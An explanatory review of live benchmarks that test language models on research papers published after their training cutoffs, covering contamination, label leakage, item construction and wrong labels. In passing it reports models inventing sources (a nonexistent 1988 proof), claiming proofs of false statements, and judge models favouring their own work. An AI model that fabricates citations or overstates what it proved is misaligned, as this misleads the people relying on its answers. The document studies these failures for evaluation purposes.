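# Testing language models on papers published after their training cutoff: construction, renewal and leakage in live benchmarks

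## Test-set contamination and the idea of testing on new papers

A benchmark is a set of questions, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. Large language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text how to continue or answer the text a user gives them. A benchmark for them may have anywhere from a hundred to many thousands of questions in a field such as mathematics, medicine or programming. Each question and its reference answer, or label, make up an item. The scorer checks the model's response against the label, and the score is usually the percentage of items the model gets right.

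Language models learn largely from text that their developers collect from the web and stop collecting some time before release. A model's reported cutoff is the date when, according to its developer, the training data end. Benchmarks are also on the web, often with their answers. Contamination occurs when test items, or material that reveals their answers, end up in the training data. A contaminated model may answer from memory, in which case its score overstates how well it would handle questions it has not seen.

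One remedy is to build the test from material published after the model's training cutoff. A live benchmark keeps replacing or adding to its items using new material, in dated releases called editions, and several live benchmarks now take that material from newly published research papers. In an invented example, a mathematician posts a paper on 10 March 2026 about a family of networks called "lantern graphs". The mathematician proves that seven colours are always enough to colour the points of such a network so that no two linked points match, and that six are sometimes too few. A benchmark builder turns the theorem into an item, "What is the smallest number of colours that suffices for every lantern graph?" The reference answer is 7, and the lantern paper is the item's source paper. In the same example, Model A has a reported cutoff of 31 January 2026 and goes on sale in May. If the developer's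 date is right, Model A cannot have learned the answer by training on the paper.

### How much a leaked test can add to a score

It is easy to inflate a model's scores on purpose by training it on the benchmarks. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares versions of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after different extra training. The version trained on 15,000 ordinary practice examples averaged 42.47% over six benchmarks. A version trained on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of all six benchmarks, 13,735 examples in total, averaged 53.27%. This contaminated version scored 40% on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, compared with 21.67% for the first version, but the two scored the same on AMC 2023, an older competition set. A third version, trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples, had a higher average (61.18%)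 than the contaminated version but scored lower on two of the six benchmarks.

Commercial models don't allow such a clean comparison, but they also show signs of contamination. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on a set of 500 programming problems that it had helped to curate in 2024. The problems come from public code repositories. Every frontier model that OpenAI probed could reproduce, for at least some tasks, either the original programmer's fix or exact details of the problem statement. OpenAI compared this to giving students the problems and solutions before a test. The students may not memorise the answers, but they will do better than students who never saw them.

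A contaminated score is therefore a mixture, which Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, treat as part true performance and part contamination. Separating the two requires knowing, for each correct response, whether the model memorised it and what the model would have answered otherwise. They used models from a suite that Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, had built for this purpose. The models come in pairs with the same training, except that the researchers inserted known numbers of copies of test items into one model's training data. Standard detectors, which look for text that a model predicts unusually well, did little better than chance on items present only once, but were almost perfect on items present 64 or 256 times. An outsider using such a detector will catch heavy contamination but miss light contamination,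 which is a good reason to prefer test items that could not have been in the training data.

### The item, the source text and the answer alone

Leakage can involve the test itself or other material. In the simplest case, the model has trained on the question together with its reference answer, as Qwen did above. OpenAI found an example in a commercial model when Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, returned details of the task's description and of the fix, including line numbers.

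Training data can also include the source text behind a test item without including the item itself. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, describes an early example. An automatic check flagged more than 90% of the items in three reading-comprehension tests as possibly contaminated. In every overlap the researchers inspected by hand, the training data held the passage but not the questions and answers, and they concluded that the model had gained only background information. That is reassuring for a reading test, since the model gets the passage during the test anyway, but much less so for an item made from a research paper, because the paper states the answer. Training on the lantern paper includes training on its answer, seven, whether or not the benchmark's own files are in the data.

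OpenAI describes a modern case of this kind. A programming task on Django had a hidden test requiring a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement did not mention. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that the parameter was added around Django 4.1. This matches Django's public release notes, which were never part of the benchmark.

Finally, an answer can leak on its own. A conference announcement that "seven colours are enough for lantern graphs" would reveal the label without containing the item or the paper. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports something similar. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work, calls for a four-part harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list the task's instructions, it listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, none of which appear in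 the instructions. Vocal ranges are in textbooks, so this example is weak evidence on its own. A comparison with an older model provides stronger evidence. According to an automatic judge, K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules while working on 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on 1 of 63.

Label leakage is any route by which the reference answer reaches the model. It includes all of these cases, as well as routes available only during the test, such as a web search.

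### Test sets inside base models

The main experiment in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* concerns base models, which have been trained on raw text but have not gone through the later, shorter phases that turn them into assistants. Other developers and academic groups build on public base models, so a leak at this stage carries over to their models.

The researchers tested four such models on 20 benchmarks. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then disabled the usual stopping signals so that it kept writing after its answer. Some models went on to write other questions from the same test set that were not in the prompt. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the complete question, all its options or accompanying text, and the reference answer matched within the same generated item. They ignored differences in case and spacing but did not accept paraphrases.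 For programming problems, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution in full, and a different working program did not count.

| Share of test items reproduced in full | ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview (Tencent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 73.8% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
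| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 80.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 5.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 34.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain the high figures. ERNIE and MiMo even reproduced a misprint, "examble", from one of the HumanEval problems. A match is weaker evidence of contamination when a test's items are designed to resemble each other. WinoGrande, a test of pronoun-like references, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word, so a model that sees one sentence can write the other without having seen it before. All four models "leaked" between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande, but the researchers do not count this as contamination.

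The low figures need more caution. A zero means that this probe extracted nothing, and the researchers say it does not show that the training data is clean. The strict rule also misses a good deal of partial reproduction. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the questions in HumanEval+ but only 6.1% of the items in full. HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's questions with more thorough checks and, in places, different reference solutions.

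To see how much the leaks might have raised scores, the researchers rescored each model with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first of the four models to last. DeepSeek lost 1.5 points, Hy3 1.3 and MiMo 5.0. The adjustment is deliberately harsh. It lowers ERNIE's GSM8K score from 91.21% to 17.21% by assuming that the model could have solved none of the leaked arithmetic problems by itself, which is hardly credible. ERNIE's true ability presumably lies between the two scores, but we can't tell where from the scores alone.

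### From fixed tests to dated material

Developers first tried to keep known tests out of the training data. The GPT-3 team searched for overlaps and tried to remove them, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* therefore compares scores on whole benchmarks with scores on the items that shared no run of about thirteen words with the training data. For most benchmarks the difference was negligible. But this comparison requires access to the training data, which only the developer has for most commercial models. Another defence is to keep the test secret. FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, is not public, so outsiders have to take the quality of its items largely on trust.

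Outsiders can use release dates to check a model for contamination without seeing its training data. In *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) collected 511 programming problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024 and tagged each with its release date, so they could score a model only on problems released after its cutoff. On LeetCode problems, GPT-4o's scores dropped sharply after its cutoff date, and a DeepSeek model's dropped sharply after its release date. Jain and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had trained on the older problems. Contest problems have since become easy for strong models. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists a top LiveCodeBench score of 91.7%, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

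*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) widened the sources of questions to include recent mathematics competitions, news articles, film synopses, public datasets and arXiv papers, and changed about a sixth of its questions at each update. (arXiv is an open repository where mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists post papers, usually before peer review.) The papers played a small part. *LiveBench* inserted misspellings into recent abstracts and scored models on restoring the original text, so the papers' findings did not affect the score.

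Later in 2024, *LiveXiv* (Shabtay, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark made entirely from papers. A model wrote questions about the figures and tables in new arXiv papers, with no human involved. A few live mathematics benchmarks followed, including RealMath, EternalMath, LemmaBench and ArXivMath, with questions based on the papers' results. ArXivMath is part of MathArena, a platform run from ETH Zurich. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that ArXivMath had accumulated 387 questions in editions from December 2025 to October 2026. One question from August concerns harmonic functions on a ball and asks for the largest area that a certain set of points on the ball's surface can approach.

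### What papers offer a test builder

A paper on arXiv carries a public date, which is needed to compare it with a model's training cutoff. The supply is also large. *LemmaBench* (2026), which tests proofs of lemmas (the intermediate results on the way to a theorem), draws on hundreds of lemmas from each week's arXiv papers. Benchmarks that need a short, checkable answer get tens of problems a month. The first automatic filter for ArXivMath, one such benchmark, discards around 95% of the papers, but the August 2026 edition still had 57 questions. Writing items by hand is slower. For *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), 49 research mathematicians contributed 100 questions over about six weeks.

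Specialists have already written the source material, and other specialists have checked it if it comes from published papers. *EternalMath* (2026) relies on this by taking its sources only from leading peer-reviewed journals and vetted preprints. But test items based on experts' work can still be faulty. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks come from the real work of programmers, as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken, mostly because of faulty tests or unclear prompts.

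Research papers are particularly useful as test material because their main results were new when they appeared. A school examination set last week may have new wording, while every method and most of the answers are decades old. If the paper's claim to novelty holds, the number of colours for lantern graphs was not in any earlier text. Dekoninck and colleagues have relied more on this novelty since August 2026, when they began to favour papers that settle open questions. For 25 of that month's 57 items, an earlier paper had stated that the answer was unknown.

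A new test item is not necessarily a hard one. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* concluded that exercise-style questions based on published research had reached their limit as a test of the best models, and asked contributors to go beyond what a paper could contain. On MathArena's research benchmarks, the leading score rose within a year from a little under 20% (GPT-5) to 80.6% (GPT-6.1 Sol).

How new a paper must be depends on the training cutoff of the model under test. *EternalMath* prefers papers from the past two years, which it presents as a structural protection against contamination. A benchmark built under that rule in March 2026 could include papers from as far back as March 2024. If it were used to test Model A, whose cutoff is the end of January 2026, some 22 months of those papers might already be in the training data, and only the papers from the last two months or less should be absent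 from it.

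## How a new paper is turned into test items

A theorem in a research paper depends on definitions, notation and assumptions spread over many pages, and the paper presents the result together with its proof. A test item must include every definition the solver needs without revealing the result, and a scorer must be able to check the answer. Most papers cannot be converted this way. Live benchmarks differ in which papers they keep, which part of a paper they use, and how much of the rewriting they leave to a language model.

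### The four stages of ArXivMath

Each ArXivMath question requires a final answer, such as a number or a formula. Dekoninck and colleagues build each edition from recent arXiv papers in four stages. A language model, GPT-6 Astra in the current version, does the first three, and a person does the last.

In the screening stage, the model accepts or rejects each paper based only on its title and abstract. It always accepts a paper if, according to the abstract, the authors disproved a conjecture, decided between competing conjectures, answered an open question in the negative, or proved a value that differs from an earlier prediction. It accepts other papers only if the abstract makes clear that the authors determined a previously unknown quantity. This is the filter mentioned earlier that discards around 95% of papers, so those papers don't have to be read in full.

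For each remaining paper, the model receives the complete TeX source, the file from which the paper is typeset, and writes at most one question. The question must define every unusual term and must not hint at the answer. The answer must be a number or a formula without English words, which rules out yes/no questions and requests for explanations. The model also copies one to four passages that support the answer. A program finds these passages in the source and adds the surrounding text.

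In the verification stage, the model gets the question and the supporting passages but not the proposed answer, so it cannot simply accept that answer. It works out its own answer and checks nine properties, including whether any definition is missing, whether exactly one answer is possible, and whether a solver could infer the answer from earlier work. A question must pass all nine checks to be kept. However, the passages normally state the paper's result, so this stage mainly tests whether the question matches the paper. If the theorem is wrong, the model will probably derive the same wrong answer.

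A human reviewer then corrects or rejects each candidate, which takes about a day per edition. Reviewers also read the models' responses after the test, because these sometimes reveal an ambiguous item. They rarely change an item at that point, since a rewrite could favour models that have already seen the item, but they remove items with serious faults.

The solvers work on a computer with mathematical software and no internet access. Until August 2026, a program compared their formulas with the labels symbolically, but it became unreliable as the answers grew more complicated. A judge model now makes the comparison. When Dekoninck and colleagues ran it on all earlier editions, it graded 99.65% of responses correctly. The judge is instructed to treat the label as authoritative and to give full credit for a correct guess.

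### One item from December 2025

The second question of the December 2025 edition comes from a paper on directed networks by Jiangdong Ai and four colleagues. The question concerns points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow between any two points and at most four at each point. Some arrows may form closed loops. The question asks what fraction of the points is always enough to delete so that no loop remains, and the label is 3/7.

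This item went through an older version of the pipeline, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote about 200 candidate questions a month from abstracts alone. The rules allowed a bound only if the abstract presented it as exact, because a question about any other bound would not have a unique answer. The figure of 3/7 is exact because some networks of seven points require three deletions. The published question defines the type of network, the deletion set and the number of arrows at a point, so a solver can understand it without the paper.

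Further automatic checks used the full paper to add conditions missing from the abstract and to discard questions whose answers were easy to infer from earlier work. Another filter removed papers that mentioned any use of AI, since a model that had helped with the research might have an advantage. Papers were also removed if the model could not confirm that at least one author had expertise in the field. About 30 questions a month passed these filters and the human review. The current four stages do not include the filters for AI use and author expertise.

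Only 10.4% of the models' attempts at the December question gave 3/7. All the others gave 2/5, the figure for a network of five points in which every pair is linked. Some models cited invented sources for 2/5. Gemini 3 Flash credited a 1988 proof of it to Speckenmeyer in more than half of its responses. A mathematician of that name worked on graphs in the 1980s, but no such proof exists.

The correct responses were incomplete too, because they found the seven-point network but did not prove that 3/7 is enough for every network. A response can therefore get full marks for finding a good example and guessing that no worse one exists, which is a real achievement but much less than the paper's. A hard paper can also produce an easy item. One January question was to find the largest share of holes that certain shapes made of squares can have as they grow. Every attempt gave the correct answer,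 1/3, mostly by using much rougher estimates than the paper's.

### The August 2026 change

By the summer of 2026, models were doing well enough that Dekoninck and colleagues wanted harder questions. They favoured papers that settle open questions and switched from abstracts to full sources. They still accept other questions if answering them took a substantial new result, because there are too few resolved open questions to fill an edition.

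The new screening instructions distinguish finding an answer from proving it, because ArXivMath scores only the final answer and a difficult proof does not make a difficult item. Suppose mathematicians had long conjectured that the lantern graphs invented for the earlier example can all be coloured with seven colours, but not all with six. A paper proving this might be a major achievement, but a solver could answer the item correctly by repeating the conjecture. If mathematicians had instead conjectured that six colours were enough, and the paper proved that seven were needed, repeating the conjecture would give the wrong answer. The instructions therefore favour papers that overturn expectations and reject most papers that confirm them.

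This improves the questions but makes ArXivMath less representative of mathematical research, much of which confirms what people already believed. The best models can still answer the questions, and GPT-6.1 Sol answered 96.5% of the August edition correctly.

### Refuted claims and formal proofs

BrokenArXiv, a sister benchmark, uses similar stages to make items that give the solver a false statement to prove. In one August item, the false statement is that there is a finite group of odd order in which two randomly chosen elements commute with probability exactly 1/17.

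At first, a model created the false statements by altering true ones from abstracts, and some were easy to refute. A February item on the light-switching puzzle Lights Out changed one condition in a theorem about all networks, and a square of four points was enough to refute the altered version. Since August, each false statement has had to be a conjecture, a prediction or a positive answer to an open question from earlier mathematics, and a main result of the source paper must refute it.

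A judge model gives no points for a claimed proof and one point for proving a different statement without saying so. Admitting failure or openly changing the statement earns two points, and saying that the statement is false earns three. The judge does not have to check difficult mathematics, because every proof of a false statement is wrong. It agreed with a human annotator on 95 of 100 responses, and the human was wrong in three of the five disagreements.

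BrokenArXiv measures honesty about failed proofs more than mathematical skill. A model that always said it could not find a proof would score 66.7%, and no open model does better. To test whether GPT-6.1 Sol avoided false claims just by rarely claiming a proof at all, Dekoninck and colleagues gave it 53 true statements corresponding to false ones in the September edition, with two attempts at each. It claimed a full proof in 66% of its responses to the true statements and in 2% of its responses to the false ones. General caution cannot explain that difference, although Dekoninck and colleagues counted the claimed proofs without grading them.

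A third benchmark, ArXivLean, gives the solver a theorem in ordinary language and in Lean, and requires a proof in Lean. Lean is a computer language for mathematics with a checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. The benchmark therefore needs neither a judge model nor a short answer that a solver could guess.

The weak point is the translation from the paper into Lean. If the translation leaves out a condition, the statement may become false or trivial, and the checker cannot detect this. Someone experienced in Lean therefore compares each formal statement with the source. The reviewer also keeps only theorems whose proofs people could reasonably write in Lean, because models score close to zero without this selection. As a result, coverage is narrow, with just over half of the active items coming from combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and finite structures.

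A failure on ArXivLean can have several causes. No model solved a March item whose proof fills almost all of a 17-page paper. The proof relies on several recent results that Lean's main library does not contain, although Dekoninck and colleagues think its length and depth were the larger obstacle. Skill with code may also matter. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 47.2% on the September edition and GPT-6.1 Sol 35.8%, although Sol came first on both of the other benchmarks.

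### Lemmas rewritten to stand alone

LemmaBench also tests proofs, but in the ordinary language of mathematics papers. A program finds the lemmas in a paper's TeX source by their formatting. Many are meaningless on their own, such as the lemma "If F is reciprocal, then G and H are even." A model has to read everything before the lemma and collect the missing definitions. Here F is a function on the positive numbers with F(x) = F(1/x), while G(t) = F(eᵗ) and H(t) = G(t) + 1. With these definitions the lemma is easy, since changing t to −t turns eᵗ into 1/eᵗ, which does not change the value of F.

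A method that takes less compute gives the model only the paragraphs that seem relevant to each symbol. *LemmaBench* compares this with giving the model all the preceding text, using 376 lemmas from August 2025. GPT-5 judged 78.5% of its rewritten lemmas to be self-contained when it read all the preceding text, and 49.4% when it read only the selected paragraphs. The benchmark therefore uses all the preceding text.

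These percentages come from each model checking its own work, so mathematicians reviewed lemmas that the models had passed. They confirmed 90.0% of GPT-5's and 96.5% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In a separate cross-check, GPT-5 examined the 254 lemmas that Gemini had extracted and passed. It accepted 183, and the human reviewers agreed with all of them. The reviewers found that 17 of the 71 it rejected were self-contained. By this count, 54 of Gemini's 254 lemmas, or 21%, were not self-contained, which is hard to reconcile with the 96.5% from the first check.

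Gemini accepted 293 of GPT-5's 296 lemmas, although human reviewers confirmed only 90% of those they checked from that set, so Gemini evidently missed many of the gaps. GPT-5 was the stricter judge and became the main extractor, but the human check suggests that about one in ten of the lemmas it passed were incomplete. A missing assumption can make a lemma impossible to prove, and the solver is then marked wrong because of a fault in the item.

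Many lemmas do not become test items. In the first edition, about 240 of 376 passed the check for self-containedness. In February 2026, after the builders added stricter filters, 358 of 677 remained, and in April, 120 of 287 did. One of the new filters removes lemmas that contain a citation, since these usually repeat known results.

Scoring is a bigger problem because a proof can take many forms. There is no reference answer to compare it with, so a judge model must assess whether the argument is valid. For the April edition, three models each wrote proofs, and the same three judged all of them.

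| Share of proofs accepted | GPT-5.5 as judge | Gemini 3.1 as judge | DeepSeek-R1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs by GPT-5.5 | 40.8% | 65.8% | 51.7% |
| Proofs by Gemini 3.1 | 30.8% | 69.2% | 44.2% |
| Proofs by DeepSeek-R1 | 27.3% | 51.8% | 40.9% |

On LemmaBench, GPT-5.5's proofs scored between 40.8% and 65.8%, depending on the judge. As judges, GPT-5.5 and Gemini each ranked their own proofs first, while DeepSeek-R1 ranked its own last. The headline result uses the strictest judge, which is sensible but does not establish how many of the proofs are correct. In the first edition, mathematicians reviewed 44 proofs and confirmed between 67% and 83% of those the judges had accepted, depending on the model. They had not yet checked proofs from later editions. LemmaBench is closer to a mathematician's daily work than a final-answer test and can use far more of each paper, but its absolute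 scores are less certain.

### Figures, text fragments and clinical cases

LiveXiv uses multiple-choice questions about a paper's figures and tables, not its main result. For the first edition, Shabtay and colleagues took 25 papers from each of ten fields in computer science, electrical engineering and biology. Software cut out the figures and tables, and GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers. For each figure, it first wrote a detailed description, then used the description and the image to write questions. For each table, it received an image and the contents as text.

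Two automatic filters followed. Llama-3.1-70B, a text-only model, tried each question several times without the image. Questions it consistently got right were removed because they did not require the image, which cut the total by about 30%. Claude Sonnet then looked at each remaining image and question and agreed or disagreed with the answer. In a preliminary manual check, this second filter reduced the wrongly labelled questions by 38.5% and removed 6.15% of the sound ones. If the 38.5% is the share of wrongly labelled questions removed, about three in five of them remained. The researchers did not add more checking models because each one might also remove questions that were correct but hard. The final set had 7,328 questions on figures and 9,000 on tables.

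Shabtay and colleagues then verified 1,000 questions by hand and compared 17 models' scores on this subset with their scores on the full set. Scores differed by an average of 2.3 percentage points, up or down, for figures and 2.1 for tables. Some scores changed more, such as Claude Sonnet's on tables, which rose from 83.5% to 89.2%. InstructBLIP, the weakest model, fell from 19.1% to 18.5% on tables. Chance explains some of these changes, since the subset had only 500 questions of each type. But wrong labels also lower scores most for models that would otherwise get the questions right, so they can hide part of the gap between strong and weak models.

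LiveXiv can show whether a model reads a chart correctly or can calculate with the numbers in a table. On average, the models answered 59.4% of the table-reading questions correctly, but only 35.6% of the arithmetic questions. A model could do well on both kinds of question and still be unable to judge whether a paper's conclusions follow from its data.

ArxivRoll makes its items mechanically from the text of recent papers. The solver puts shuffled pieces of text back in order in a sequencing item, fills a gap in a cloze item, and predicts what comes next in a prediction item. The label is the original text, so no model has to extract an answer and risk getting it wrong, and the item works even if the paper's claims are false. The drawback is that the test measures how well a model reconstructs scientific prose. Another order or wording may make equally good sense, and a solver may find the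 right one from style and grammar without following the argument. Cloze items are also used to detect whether a model has seen a text before.

LiveClin uses reports of individual patients and presents each case in stages, with questions along the way. This can test whether a model makes sensible decisions as new findings arrive, which a single question about the final diagnosis cannot do. The labels are limited by their source, because a case report records what happened to one patient, and another doctor might reasonably have ordered a different test or treatment. The builders started with 2,150 cases and kept 1,407, losing about 35%. LemmaBench lost a similar share of lemmas in its first edition, while ArXivMath rejects a far larger share of papers at its first stage. The difference from ArXivMath is not surprising, since case reports already resemble a series of clinical decisions, whereas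 few mathematics papers have a main result that fits a short, exact answer.

### Whether the question writer has an advantage

A model may score higher on test questions it wrote, because it processes its own wording more easily or because it chose results of a kind it can work out. A model that filters questions may remove those it would have answered incorrectly. Both concerns apply to existing benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra prepares the questions for ArXivMath, and OpenAI's models hold the top three places in MathArena's overall ranking. In LiveXiv, Claude Sonnet filtered the questions and then scored 83.5% on tables, 21 points ahead of the next model. Shabtay and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's role may have favoured it.

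To test whether writing the questions helps a model, Shabtay and colleagues rebuilt the first edition with the roles reversed, so that Claude wrote the questions and GPT-4o filtered them. Most models kept a similar rank, and Claude stayed first on both figures and tables. GPT-4o fell four places on figures when it no longer wrote the questions, but kept its rank on tables. Its score on figures changed by 4.74%, in the opposite direction from the scores of all 16 other models. Shabtay and colleagues conclude that writing the questions gives a model some advantage.

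The swap does not measure Claude's own advantage, because Claude either wrote or filtered the questions in both versions. A lead of 21 points is probably too large to come from filtering alone, but measuring how much filtering contributes would require a version made without Claude.

Dekoninck and colleagues ran a broader test for ArXivMath, applying the pipeline to September's papers with three models as question writers. They produced 65 questions with each model and tested four solvers on all three sets. To limit work and cost, they skipped the human review and gave the solvers no tools.

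| Score of each solver | Questions by GPT-6.1 Sol | Questions by Opus 5.5 | Questions by Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.1% | 90.0% | 89.2% |
| Opus 5.5 | 83.9% | 82.3% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 76.2% | 72.3% | 51.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 58.5% | 60.8% | 47.7% |

The solvers finished in the same order on all three sets, and models did not generally do best on their own questions. Gemini did worst on the questions it had written. The gaps between solvers varied with the writer, though. Gemini led DeepSeek by nearly 18 points on Sol's questions but by only 4 on Gemini's. Gemini's questions may have been harder, or more of them may have had faults that a human reviewer would have caught. The test also cannot detect a bias that all three writers share, such as a preference for results that are easy for language models to state.

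ArXivMath ranks models much as a human-written test does, which would be unlikely if its questions mainly rewarded familiarity with the writer's style. The human-written test is FrontierMath, whose problems are written by experts. Across the 28 models that have taken both ArXivMath and FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4, the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line.

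The correlation is less informative about small advantages. Almost any two good mathematics tests will correlate highly across a group that contains both weak and very strong models. An extra three points for one company's models would barely lower the correlation but could change which model comes first. The correlation also does not show that individual items are correct, since a few wrong labels would lower most models' scores without changing their order much.

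### Wrong labels

A label can be wrong because the paper is wrong. ArXivMath's older filter for author expertise was meant to reduce this risk. Its current preference for overturned conjectures may increase it, since a surprising result is more likely to contain a mistake than an expected one. ArXivMath also ties each question to one version of a paper, so if a later version corrects the theorem, the label stays wrong until someone notices.

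Older literature is not always a reliable check. In the experiment with true and false statements described above, GPT-6.1 Sol gave the wrong verdict in four responses, all to the same question. Each time it relied on a well-known theorem from 1996, to which the new source paper gives a counterexample. The benchmark's scoring assumes that the new paper is correct, so if the paper were mistaken, the model would have lost the same points for correct answers.

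A label can also be wrong because information was lost or misread when the paper was turned into an item, as with LemmaBench's missing definitions and GPT-4o's errors in reading figures. Such faults become more common when builders select for difficulty. For Apex, an earlier set of competition problems, Dekoninck and colleagues kept only problems that the leading models had failed to solve. At a late stage they still had 24, but closer checking showed that 12 of these had a flaw that explained why no model could solve them. The flaws occurred even though the original problems came from competitions, which prepare them carefully.

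Wrong labels also matter at the top of a leaderboard. The August edition of ArXivMath has 57 questions, so one wrong label lowers the score of a model that answered correctly by about 1.8 points. GPT-6.1 Sol missed only two questions, so a single wrong label could account for half of its errors. However, Sol presented all of its wrong answers as guesses. This is some evidence against a labelling error, because a model that had solved a mislabelled problem would be more likely to answer confidently.

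Sol reached the same answer as the label on 55 questions without access to the paper. Nearly all of those labels must be right, unless Sol had seen the answers or made the same mistakes as the authors. LemmaBench's results don't support a similar conclusion, because its strictest judge rejected 59% of the best model's proofs in April, and faulty lemmas may have caused an unknown number of those failures.

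## What a publication date after the cutoff guarantees

Let D be the date an item's answer first became public, and T the date of the latest material in the model's training data.

1. The answer was not public before D.
2. The training data contain nothing later than T.
3. D is later than T.
4. Therefore, the model cannot have memorised the answer.

In the lantern-graph example, D is 10 March 2026, when the paper went onto arXiv, and T is 31 January 2026, Model A's reported cutoff. The conclusion follows if both dates are right, but a benchmark builder can only check D by searching for earlier appearances of the answer, and usually cannot check T. *Large Language Models* (2024) formalizes the same problem for economists who use language models to make predictions. Because the researcher does not know what a model was trained on, they rely on a guarantee about the training data, and the test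 is valid for any model that satisfies it. A reported cutoff is one such guarantee, and its strength depends on how accurately the developer has described the training data.

### When the answer first became public

A paper's publication date shows only when that document appeared. If one of the lantern paper's authors had presented the theorem in a recorded talk in December 2025, or a doctoral student had proved it in a thesis that a university put online that autumn, D would fall before Model A's cutoff even though the paper is from March. The same problem arises when a new paper restates a lemma that specialists have known for years. LemmaBench filters out lemmas with citations, which removes many of these restatements but misses those stated without one.

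In biomedicine, a study often appears as a preprint before a journal publishes it. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) therefore dates each paper by its earliest appearance on a preprint server, on the journal's website or in a print issue. Its 25 tasks come from studies that first appeared between July and September 2026, drawn from an initial pool of 404,019 records in PubMed, an index of biomedical literature. Each task gives a model a study's research question, and the model has to find suitable public data and analyse them. The dating rule excluded 95 candidates that had earlier preprints but would have counted as new by their journal dates alone.

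The date of a revised version can also mislead readers about when its contents became public. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) set ten research questions in mathematics whose answers they had not yet published. The second version of the paper, dated 17 March 2026, includes the solutions, but these had been on the project's website since 13 February. Li and colleagues found that databases may also make a paper look older than it is, by giving 1 January as the date when the exact day and month are missing. This error is harmless because it might lead a benchmark builder to exclude a usable paper, but not to admit an old one.

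Searching for earlier answers is harder than checking dates. ArXivMath's original check for answers that follow from earlier work covered only work that the paper cited, so it could miss answers in work that the authors had not found. Abouzaid and colleagues tested AI systems on about 20 candidate questions before choosing ten. One condition for keeping a question was that the systems had not found an existing answer unknown to its author.

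The best evidence that an answer is new is an earlier paper that describes the question as open. Nearly half of ArXivMath's August items have such a paper. It shows that its authors knew of no answer when they wrote it. If it came out in 2019, though, someone may have settled the question in 2023 without the 2026 paper's authors noticing.

Even when the publication date is correct, a model's developer may have received the answer privately before then. Abouzaid and colleagues mention that mathematicians use AI tools to check manuscripts for errors. If an author uploads a manuscript to a chatbot before posting it on arXiv, the AI company receives it before publication. Whether the company trains on it depends on the author's settings and the company's terms. Test answers probably seldom leak this way, but only the companies could say how often it happens. Strictly, D should be the date when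 the answer first became available to the developer.

### Labels that appear later than the paper

Some answers do not exist when the paper comes out. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict what will happen to research. In one task, the model sees the title, abstract and author names for each of four papers from the 2025 meeting of ACL or NAACL, two conferences on language technology, and picks the one that will have the most citations. The correct answers come from Google Scholar citation counts collected in November 2025. In another task, the model predicts whether a paper will appear in the main proceedings, appear in a secondary collection or win one of two levels of award. Those answers come from the conferences' official lists.

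A model can be trained on such a paper without the label appearing in its training data. Ye and colleagues used January 2025 as the dividing date for all but one of their models. Some of the papers were probably already online as preprints by then, which would invalidate questions about their results but not questions about their citations in November. For these items, D is the date of the label.

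The exception was GPT-5.2, which had a reported cutoff of 31 August 2025, so the researchers moved its dividing date to 1 September. By then NAACL and ACL had met and announced their awards. For this model, only the awards from EMNLP, which met in November, are safely later than the cutoff. Citation counts become public more gradually than awards. The November totals did not exist in August, but the August totals were already public, and a paper with a large lead then was probably still ahead three months later.

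The researchers also wrote questions about the scores that AI systems will reach on other benchmarks in the following year. These questions give the strongest possible protection against leaked answers, because no one has the answers when the model responds. However, the results take a year to arrive, and the questions test forecasting, which is a different skill from solving the problem in a paper. Ye and colleagues also point out that citations and awards are imperfect measures of an idea's quality, since they depend partly on visibility.

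### Reported and effective cutoffs

A benchmark that compares several models on the same items has to use the latest of their cutoffs. The eight models in BioStudyBench have reported cutoffs from September 2025 (Qwen3.8 27B) to June 2026 (Claude Opus 5.5), so its clean window, the span of publication dates later than all of these cutoffs, opens on 1 July 2026. A test of Qwen alone could have included papers from October 2025 onwards. Several developers give only the month of the cutoff, so a study published on 1 July may be only one day newer than the latest training data for Opus 5.5.

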